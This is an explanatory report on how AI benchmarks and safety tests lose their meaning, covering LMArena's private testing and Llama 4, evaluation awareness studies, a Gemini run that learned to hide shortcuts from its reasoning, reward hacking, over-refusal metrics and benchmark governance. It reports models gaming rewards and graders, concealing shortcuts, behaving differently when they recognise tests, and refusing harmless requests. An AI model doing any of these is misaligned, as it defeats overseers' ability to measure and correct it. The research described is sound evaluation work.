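LMArena argues that models cannot prepare for its test because about 70% of prompts each month are new. In Cohere's records, however, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The larger problem is that a developer can prepare without the exact prompts, by learning what kinds of request Arena's visitors make and which answers they like. For example, one sample of 33,000 Arena conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

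Secondary accounts sometimes mix up these results. The Decoder, for example, writes that controlled experiments with near-identical variants produced a gain of about 100 points from ten entries. That figure came from the first simulation, and the live test with identical models found a gap of 17 points.

### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, the month *The Leaderboard Illusion* came out, Meta's Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was not the version of Maverick that Meta had released to the public. Meta had customised the leaderboard version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to produce answers that people would prefer. The paper's published abstract describes an unnamed developer that tested 27 private variants before one of its models appeared in second place, and 27 is also the paper's count for Meta.

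Users noticed the difference and complained. According to The Decoder, Meta later acknowledged that it had used a version optimised for the leaderboard, and the unmodified Maverick did significantly worse when Arena ranked it.

Arena partly blamed Meta, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had interpreted Arena's policy in a way Arena did not expect and should have made clear that the model was customised. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version and promised to update its rules.

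The experimental model's score was misleading because people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Selection luck alone does not explain the score. More votes would have made it more precise, but visitors might well have continued to prefer the experimental model. A leaderboard can prevent this kind of mismatch only by checking that it ranks the version developers release.

The episode also shows how much tuning for votes can affect a model's rank. Both versions belonged to the same model family, but the one customised for human preference ranked much higher. The votes cannot establish whether it was also more useful outside Arena.

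### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena rejected the claim that it favours large developers. It said any developer could submit as many private variants as it had capacity to test, and that large companies test more because they build more models. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. However, Cohere says it had never tested private variants before its experiments for the paper, so its total is poor evidence of how smaller developers normally use the service.

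The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. Arena says it published its policy on 1 March 2024, and the following month Willison (2024) quoted the part that allows anonymous tests of unreleased models. The existence of private testing was therefore public, but in its reply to the paper, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants. Developers who had read only the earlier wording might not have realised that they could choose the best of 27 variants.

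Arena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard, giving its own figure of 40.9%. The figures differ mostly because of how open models are defined. The lower one covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the paper's estimate to 38.6%, close to Arena's. This does not settle whether the distribution is fair, because many open models share that percentage.

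Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), models in the top ten had three times the normal weight in the selection of models to show. This is reasonable for a popular website, but it also gives leading developers more data that they can use to stay ahead.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had appeared in few or no battles over about seven weeks in spring 2025, although Arena had officially retired only 47. This affected 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. The old scores of models that Arena stops showing can become misleading as visitors' requests change. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a retired model that is good at Russian cannot benefit from the increase. In a simulation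 with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final order.

In May 2025, Arena agreed to publish a list of retired models, said explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants, and promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes.

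New votes reduce the effect of luck because they come after the developer has made its choice. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and Arena combines those with 2,000 new ones, the expected error falls to about 7 points. If Arena counts only the new votes, the selection bias disappears.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter in one respect. Any model that a developer has tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes, however many variants the developer tried. The rules do not include the number of votes required.

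Arena's rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a model on the leaderboard before its official release must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. A written promise is easier to enforce than an unstated expectation, though Arena still has to notice any difference.

The paper's main demands were that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to a few variants, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither. It still sends private results only to the developer. The developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, whereas tests of public models continue until Arena publishes the score.

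A lower minimum number of votes also lets a developer exploit luck more. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it considers a score stable, though it says it typically collects more. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average, compared with 13 points at 3,000 votes. Labelling such a score preliminary warns readers but does not correct the score.

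Arena has also weakened its promises about data. In its 2025 policy, Arena committed to releasing all the votes used for the public leaderboard, but in the current one it says it releases "a fraction" of the data it collects. Outsiders can examine the ranking code, but they cannot fully reproduce the ranking without all the votes.

### From university project to paid evaluator

Arena's early money came from grants and donations, with donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Kaggle, which belongs to Google, one of the developers Arena ranks. The founders set up a company in April 2025, when they had not yet settled on a business model. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) quotes their promise that the leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider".

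The company raised $100 million the next month and launched its first commercial service, AI Evaluations, in September. Developers and other businesses pay for detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. By January 2026, annualised revenue had passed $30 million and investors had put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

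Arena's annualised revenue reached $100 million in June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). This figure projects recent sales over a full year, so Arena had not necessarily earned that much. Its chief executive acknowledged that customers pay for what they use and that the revenue is not recurring, so a large customer could reduce its spending fairly quickly.

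In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of Arena's first donors.

### Whether anonymous votes keep the ranking neutral

Arena defends its neutrality mainly by pointing to its method. Visitors choose the questions, are not paid to vote, and do not know which model wrote which answer. A developer that buys an evaluation cannot tell visitors how to vote. The founders also say that a biased leaderboard would damage the company because its business depends on public trust.

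These measures do protect the votes, but Arena's staff still decide which models to show and how often, how many private variants to accept, what data to share and when to retire a model. Most of Singh and colleagues' complaints concern these decisions. Arena says it adjusts its calculations so that showing one model more often does not bias the scores, but this does not equalise the data that developers receive.

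The developers ranked on Arena's public leaderboard also pay for private tests before release. In *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, the investment research firm Sacra says that even the appearance that money affects the ranking could harm Arena. Credit-rating agencies face a similar conflict when the companies they rate pay them.

Arena was already testing many unreleased models privately before it had a paid service. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public models. Now that developers pay for such tests, a limit of three variants could reduce Arena's revenue. Publishing every private score could also drive customers away, since developers may not want the public to see how their rejected models performed.

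There is no evidence here that a payment has changed a model's rank. The unequal testing and data access that the paper describes came before the paid service, so they had other causes, such as the popularity of large developers' models. Competition among Arena's customers may discourage it from favouring one of them, because the others would object. That competition is less likely to protect small developers and the public from rules that suit all the large customers.

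Arena has also begun to produce scores that do not come from votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a measure of how reliably AI agents use a command line. A simple set of rules identified the agents' errors until October 2026, when an AI judge replaced it. Anonymous voting cannot protect this score from bias, so its impartiality depends on how Arena chooses and checks the judge.

The same month, Arena introduced an alignment ranking, which covers whether models take actions users did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. When it announced its new funding, Arena said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether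 AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on this role.

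## Safety tests that enter the training process

Arena's alignment ranking gives developers one more safety score to improve. Developers have a duty to fix the faults that safety tests find, a duty they don't have with mathematics tests. If a developer finds that its model sends payroll files to strangers, it has to train the model to stop, and it will usually check the result with the same kind of test that found the fault. When the score rises, the model may be safer in general, or only in situations that resemble the test.

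### Three ways for a safety score to lose its meaning

Suppose a test contains 200 mailboxes, and in each one the office assistant has to summarise a day's messages and ignore a planted request to forward the payroll file. Suppose also that the assistant fails in 4% of cases like these.

The developer could write several thousand practice mailboxes with planted requests and reward the model for ignoring those requests. The model might learn to take instructions only from its user, as the developer wants, or it might learn that emails about payroll are suspicious. Testing the model on another 200 mailboxes of the same kind would not reveal which it had learned.

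Hubinger and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic programming environments, where it learned to earn rewards by cheating (reward hacking). It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious actors. The team then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer with only the chat tests would have thought the problem was solved. Because the team deliberately taught the model about cheating, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

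A developer can also spoil a safety score without training on the test, by using the score to choose between versions of a model. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 4% and their errors are independent, each will fail on 8 of the 200 mailboxes on average, but the best of the ten will fail on only about 4. The developer would then report a failure rate of 2%, half the true rate. This matters more when failures are rare, because the same luck would add only a few points to a capability score of 80% and hardly change anyone's impression of the model.

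The remaining possibility is that the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Let *f* be its failure rate when it believes that a situation is real and *g* its failure rate when it believes that it is being tested. If it takes a share *q* of test items for tests, and a share *r* of real situations for tests as well, then

failure rate in use − failure rate on the test = (*q* − *r*)(*f* − *g*).

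With *f* at 4%, *g* at 1%, *q* at 80% and *r* at 50%, the model fails 1.6% of the test items and 2.5% of real cases. The gap disappears if the model cannot tell tests from real use, or if it can but behaves the same in both. (The formula assumes that the model's belief is the only relevant difference between the two settings.)

These effects can add up. Suppose two versions of a model fail equally often in real use, but one recognises more tests and behaves better in them. A developer that chooses by safety score will pick that version without knowing why it scored better.

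### Why the loss is harder to notice

When a capability score is inflated, customers soon find out, as they did with Llama 4. A company that buys a model to do its accounts will see errors in its invoices.

Safety failures can be too rare to show up in a test and hard for users to notice. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions has a 95% chance of completing a 500-item test without a failure, even if nobody has optimised it for the test. At a million sessions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times daily. A user whose assistant wrongly forwarded a payroll file might still get an accurate summary of their email and see no sign of the mistake. Some failures, such as helping someone make a pathogen, are also too dangerous to wait for evidence from real use.

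*Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is monitoring after release. The article cites a report by the US standards agency NIST in describing this as much less developed than testing before release. It also claims that any fixed safety benchmark "inevitably" loses its signal as developers optimise for it. This goes further than its evidence, which is mostly about leaked capability tests, and the article does not say how quickly the signal is lost.

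### The penalty that reached a Gemini model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google reported a training run that accidentally tested what happens when training acts on that text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) says that a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get credit for a task without properly doing it, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

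Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

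Silent shortcuts may have roughly quadrupled, even though someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs of cheating in its solutions, it took about 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. This estimate is rough because features associated with cheating are not a count of cheating.

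The measure improved because the penalty acted on what the model wrote. Suppose the model earns one point for passing a task and loses half a point if its reasoning discusses a shortcut. On a task it can properly solve 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, an openly discussed shortcut earns 0.5 and an unmentioned one earns 1. Training strengthens whatever earns most, so it favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it. This is an example of causal Goodhart, because the penalty changed what the model wrote about shortcuts without removing the incentive to take them.

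The comparison run supports this explanation. When Google shielded the reasoning from the penalty, the amount of cheating-related language stayed roughly constant throughout training. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This was only one small run, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in a production model. Even before the penalty had much effect, the model failed to mention about one in nine of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning was never a complete check.

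Developers also have less reason to trust a model's written reasoning the better the model can control it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more of this control than any other current model on a benchmark called CoTControl. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not exist yet.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2025, by asking nine frontier models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Its two corresponding authors work at the UK AI Security Institute.

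In the newer study, each model answers up to five closed questions about a transcript, such as whether it looks like part of a benchmark. The transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test. Both studies report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

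| Models | AUROC, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| Best result in the 2025 study | 0.83 (0.95 on agent tasks) |
| Anthropic, three models | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI, three models | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google, two models | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

In each closed family, the newest model did best. Size may explain some of this, since Anthropic's lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and its highest from Claude Opus 4.6, a large one. The two studies used different transcripts, so their figures are not directly comparable.

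When six of the models judged genuine programming sessions, about half of their answers wrongly pointed to a test. Every model rated sessions with Claude as more real than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, and the model that produced the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The wording of the question also mattered. GPT-5.4 almost never thought that GDPval or a small version of SWE-bench looked like a test when asked about the motive for the request, but it nearly always did when asked about the origin of the same transcripts.

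Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit because they ask the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never do so unprompted while working. However, a model could hide that it recognises a test, and neither study could check for that.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internals of six open models. They built a detector from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a test or a real user. In every model, the detector separated real conversations from items in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Choosing the best of many layers inflates this figure somewhat, and some of the separation may reflect differences in topic and style between real conversations and MASK items.

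The same models rarely mentioned being tested. The researchers collected 3,000 answers to MASK prompts from each model, and another model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The detector's reading of a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned a test. A tester who reads only a model's answers could therefore miss most of its awareness of being tested.

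### Whether recognition changes behaviour

These results concern *q* − *r* in the formula above. The evidence is less consistent on *f* − *g*, the difference that recognition makes to behaviour.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested also refused more often and got higher safety scores. But the request itself could cause both the awareness and the refusal, since a crude request for bomb instructions looks like a test and also deserves a refusal. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) provided stronger evidence that awareness affects refusals by changing the internal signals associated with awareness while keeping the requests the same. This changed how often models complied with harmful requests.

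Other researchers have found that recognising a test has less effect on a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently between models. That would explain some of the disagreement, because results from one model may not hold for another.

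How often models mention that they are being tested depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned it in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found extremely low rates among frontier models, though its researchers think models probably sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it.

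Developers' reports give much higher figures for alignment tests, which often put a model in a contrived dilemma. As Li and colleagues note, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. If its safety scores improved over the same period, some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. When Anthropic altered the model's internal signals, its safety-related behaviour changed.

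According to Heidari and colleagues, a 2026 Anthropic system card reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

Developers' safety documents now regularly cover evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) has sections on models' limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations and on the contamination of evaluation data, and outside reviewers have to judge how far to rely on these arguments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers awareness together with deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit it, although in rare cases it tried to game its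 grading during training.

### Safety scores that mostly track something else

An earlier criticism of safety benchmarks was that scores may rise simply because models become more capable, without any gaming. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on its results across ordinary benchmarks, and compared it with the model's results on safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 both for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Developers could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which is what the title refers to. For tests of knowledge useful in making weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models have more of this knowledge and so score as less safe.

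A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability, because a model needs knowledge to avoid misconceptions. But a rising score on such a test is weak evidence of any special effort on safety. The correlations also describe the models of that time. Once developers train for a particular safety test, its score can rise without any change in general ability.

Later work has found that safety results depend on the test. Wang and colleagues noted that a weaker model can look safer on AgentHarm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) examines models after extra training on harmless tasks. The same kind of training appeared to make models safer or less safe depending on the benchmark and how answers were judged. Longer training generally improved both task performance and safety.

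A safety score can also reward a model just for refusing often. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares how often models refuse requests about biological research with how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It measures how well they do this with Youden's J, the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model but had a J close to zero. Grok 4.20 had a higher J than Claude Opus 4.7 and refused about half as often.

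This matters more when developers use the score to guide training. Suppose one version of a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones, for a J value of 0.10, and another refuses 60% and 5%, for a J value of 0.55. A developer that selects by refusal rate on harmful requests will release the first, which blocks more of them but is useless to most biologists. More test questions would not correct this choice.

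### Separate tests for repair and for verification

Developers can reasonably defend training on safety tests, because leaving a known dangerous fault in place to keep the test out of training would put users at risk. A safety test is useful partly because it helps engineers find what to repair. The conflict arises only when developers must also use the same test to prove that the repair worked.

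Using two tests could serve both aims:

1. The developer uses a repair test as often as it likes and trains on its scenarios.
2. Someone outside the training team holds a verification test with other kinds of scenario.
3. The developer names the version it intends to release, and the holder runs the verification test on that version.
4. If the model fails, the developer learns exactly what happened. Those scenarios move to the repair test, and the holder writes new ones before the next attempt.

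Randomly splitting one pool of items would not be enough. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a set of reasoning puzzles, its score rose just as much on the other half. For the office assistant, the repair test could use planted emails, while the verification test might use shared documents, calendar entries and quite different temptations. In Hubinger's experiment, a verification test of agent tasks would have caught what the chat-like tests missed.

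The number of attempts also has to be small. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would still pass this test 5% of the time. If a developer submits ten such versions and the results are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

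Good scenarios take skilled people a long time to write, and some must be replaced each time a model fails and the developer learns the details. Withholding those details would make the scenarios last longer but leave a known danger unfixed. For serious faults, it is better to share the details and replace the scenarios.

Google's policy on written reasoning follows a similar principle. It penalises shortcuts but leaves the reasoning alone, so the reasoning can still help reveal them. The separation is incomplete, because a developer that keeps discarding versions whose reasoning mentions cheating also selects for versions that don't mention it.

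Hiding the prompts of a verification test prevents training on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar prompt as a test. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a partial remedy in which the tester takes real conversations, removes the last answer from each, and has the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even when they replaced the last nine messages, so the conversations may not look entirely natural to the new model. They recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to every safety result.

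Researchers with access to a model's internals may be able to make it behave during tests as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this by adjusting the internal signals of a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. For a closed model, only the developer and evaluators it gives access to can use this method. An evaluator without that access may have to report neither a pass nor a fail if the model keeps recognising its tests, as the evaluator in Anthropic's system card did.

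## Rules for who holds, runs and retires a test

A verification test works only if developers have not seen its questions, because they can train on any that are public. But keeping the questions private also prevents everyone else from checking them, so the public has to trust the organisation that holds them, which may sell services to the companies it tests. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues try to resolve this conflict.

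### Secret questions with a public design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the stored answers and the rules for scoring a model's replies. The design is the ability the makers want to measure and their evidence that the test measures it. Truong and colleagues would keep the content secret and publish the design. The group behind the ferry test would publish which kinds of arithmetic the test covers, how hard the problems are and whether scores predict how well models do real calculations, but would keep the 200 problems secret.

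They compare five existing tests with this ideal.

| Test | Content | Design | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US college admission test | Secret | Public, with studies of how well scores predict college grades | Its security rules assume human test-takers |
| Face-recognition tests by the US agency NIST | Secret, often even after the test | Partly public | Outsiders learn little about the exact tasks |
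| Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards | Secret | Mostly undisclosed | Scale AI also sells training data, which may resemble its tests |
| Arena | New questions from visitors | Partly public | Large developers get more data and private tests |
| Stanford's HELM | Public | Public | Models can train on the questions |

The SAT is their main example of the right balance, but AI tests are harder to keep secret. A student remembers only a few questions, but a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send every question there in full, and the developer can store them. NIST has less of this problem because vendors submit their face-recognition algorithms to it, whereas frontier developers seldom hand over a closed model.

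The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count them as content and criticise Arena for publishing its formula, yet they also want benchmarks to explain how they calculate scores. They cite a theoretical case for some secrecy, an economic model by Ederer and colleagues in which an employer hides how much each target counts so that workers spread their effort. Such secrecy can work better than the best open scheme if workers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the employer does. But readers need the scoring rule to understand a result. GDPval's 74%, for instance, is less impressive once readers know that it includes ties.

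Publishing a test's design does not reveal faulty questions. Errors in FrontierMath, for example, went undetected for a long time. Outsiders can find such errors if testers publish the questions after their last use, but that is too late for anyone who has already relied on the scores.

### What each rule prevents

Testers can choose from several rules, and each stops only some kinds of optimisation.

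| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answers | Training on the answer key | Solving the questions and training on those solutions |
| Withhold the questions as well | Memorising them | Practice on similar tasks, and leaks through the developer's servers |
| Replace questions regularly | Lasting gains from a leak | Practice on the format |
| Limit submissions and feedback | Tuning to the hidden questions | Unlimited tests on an imitation |
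| Have an outside body run the test | Choosing a favourable harness or the best of many runs | All training and tuning before the test |
| Test the released model | Special versions made for the test | Tuning the released model itself |
| Use secure computing | Copying of questions by the developer or of the model by the tester | All training and tuning before the test |
| Retire the test at a set point | Reliance on a leaked or saturated test | Optimisation before that point |

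Withholding only the answers works if they take a lot of work to produce. A developer could solve 200 ferry problems in an afternoon. Romer made a similar objection to the planned FrontierMath holdout.

Replacing test questions regularly is a common recommendation, including in the European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025). It makes scores harder to compare over time, because the new questions may be easier than the old ones. The tester can run older models on the new questions, but this costs money and is impossible once a developer has withdrawn a model. Keeping some old questions in each new edition for comparison is cheaper, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

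Limits on submissions work best with a final test set that nobody has used before. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, teams saw their scores on one hidden set while they worked, so they could tune their entries to it. After the contest closed, the organisers scored the entries once on a second hidden set, which teams therefore could not use to choose between versions.

An outside body can also commit to publishing everything it finds. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan writes its own safety tests, keeps the items private, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. This prevents developers from hiding bad scores, but they can still practise on similar attacks.

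The rule about released models is harder to apply when a product contains more than one model. In June 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked some questions to Claude Fable 5 or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The newsletter article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests when Opus answered the blocked questions, and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own ability, so testers need to state which one they are reporting.

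Secure computing could keep the questions from the developer and the model from the tester. Each side supplies its part in encrypted form. A protected area of a processor decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the score. In *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers could submit a model in a container, a sealed package that others can run remotely. Either way, someone has to provide enough secure hardware to run a frontier model, and both sides have to trust it.

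The condition for retiring a test should be fixed in advance, such as a date, a number of uses or a level of saturation. Otherwise, whoever controls the test can keep it while the ranking is favourable and drop it when a competitor takes the lead.

### ARC Prize's verified results

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs the ARC-AGI tests, which are puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge. Under its current rules, very few people have access to the private tasks, which it uses for its contest. It tests commercial models on a separate "semi-private" set, so called because the tasks have to go to outside servers. In ARC-AGI-2, both sets have 120 tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

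ARC Prize runs the verified tests itself and requires developers to agree not to keep the data. It tells them not to expect repeated tests for improving a model. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, which limits how long a leak matters.

Results appear within 30 days of a model's release, and sponsors cannot delay them. For an unreleased model, the 30 days start only when the developer releases it, so a developer could see a poor score for an early version and drop that version without the public finding out.

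ARC Prize compares scores on public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks. Models have had more exposure to the public tasks. If their semi-private scores rise to match their public scores, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working when both scores approach 100%, because the gap then closes even without a leak.

ARC Prize uses a similar comparison when it verifies outside submissions. For ARC-AGI-2, it accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. With 120 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the tasks were a random sample, chance variation in the semi-private score alone would put an honest submission outside the limit about half the time. The true rate may be lower because the two sets are closely matched in difficulty, but the limit is still strict for such a small test.

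The ban on keeping data can also prevent a test from being run. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it store their prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests. In early September 2026, Willison noted that the model still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3.

An outside tester still has to choose a harness, and developers may object to the choice. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticises ARC Prize's harness for discarding the model's reasoning after each move and deleting its oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its products.

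In September, ARC Prize said it would report results from both a standard harness and one that uses each developer's own memory features. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. OpenAI's announcement featured the higher figure. Although ARC Prize had clearly labelled the two conditions, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage, like others', compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

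ARC Prize does not seem to apply all its rules strictly. It caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, which limits how far a developer can raise a score with more computing power. The Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each, and the published policy lists no exception.

Another rule admits commercial models only if their service earns more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has to build models that work well in general. The rule excludes small developers from the verified ranking, and Meta's Llama 4 shows that a large company may tune for a leaderboard too.

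Donations fund ARC Prize, which has announced five AI labs as sponsors of ARC-AGI-3. A March 2026 version of its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* lists Google's $100,000 as the largest disclosed donation. The current policy denies sponsors access to hidden tasks and special influence over the benchmarks, and staff with an interest in a lab stay out of decisions about that lab. But in March, ARC Prize's donation page still offered selected donors places in advisory groups "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". A developer that helped set those criteria could start preparing for the next test before its competitors, even without seeing any tasks. An academic panel reviews the policy but does not check every result.

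### MLCommons' AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit with many industry members. It tests whether chatbots give harmful answers in 12 categories. Because it tests safety, developers want to use it to fix their models as well as to get a final grade. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to use the benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* sets out the rules for version 1.1, from 2025, which provide 12,000 practice prompts for each language and keep another 12,000 hidden until the official test.

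| Version | Prompts | Who judges the answers | Can the developer publish the result as an official grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | An open model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, for practice | An open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, for practice | MLCommons' private models | No |
| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private models | Yes |

After an official AILuminate test, the developer gets grades but no list of the prompts that its system failed. The grades mostly depend on a comparison with a reference system, which is based on the safest small open models. A system graded "Good" gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, this covers failure rates from 1% to 3%. "Excellent" requires a failure rate below a fixed limit of 0.1%, or fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 prompts. AILuminate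 does not measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused everything could get the top grade.

MLCommons asks developers not to train on the practice prompts, but has no obvious way to stop them. It also recommends using the offline practice test to adjust a system repeatedly before the official test. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that the practice and official prompts come from one pool. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a system should score about the same on each.

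The hidden set can expose a model that has memorised practice prompts, but probably not one that has learned to handle only this style of prompt. Any two test sets drawn from the same pool have this weakness. The online practice test also lets developers learn what the private judges accept before they take the official test.

By May 2026, MLCommons had tested 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Sponsors help fund its benchmark, and at the benchmark's launch they could choose to have their systems included in the public results. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have worked on it alongside academics and civil society groups.

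In its defence, MLCommons cites its open process and its use of several outside suppliers for the prompts. It also argues that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat, which is hard to accept because MLCommons promotes the grades as a guide for buyers. Hiding the prompts and the judges offers better protection against cheating.

### A simulated market with private tests

Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when benchmarks become private. Six invented developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, while funders, a regulator and the media react to events. Language models make the main strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

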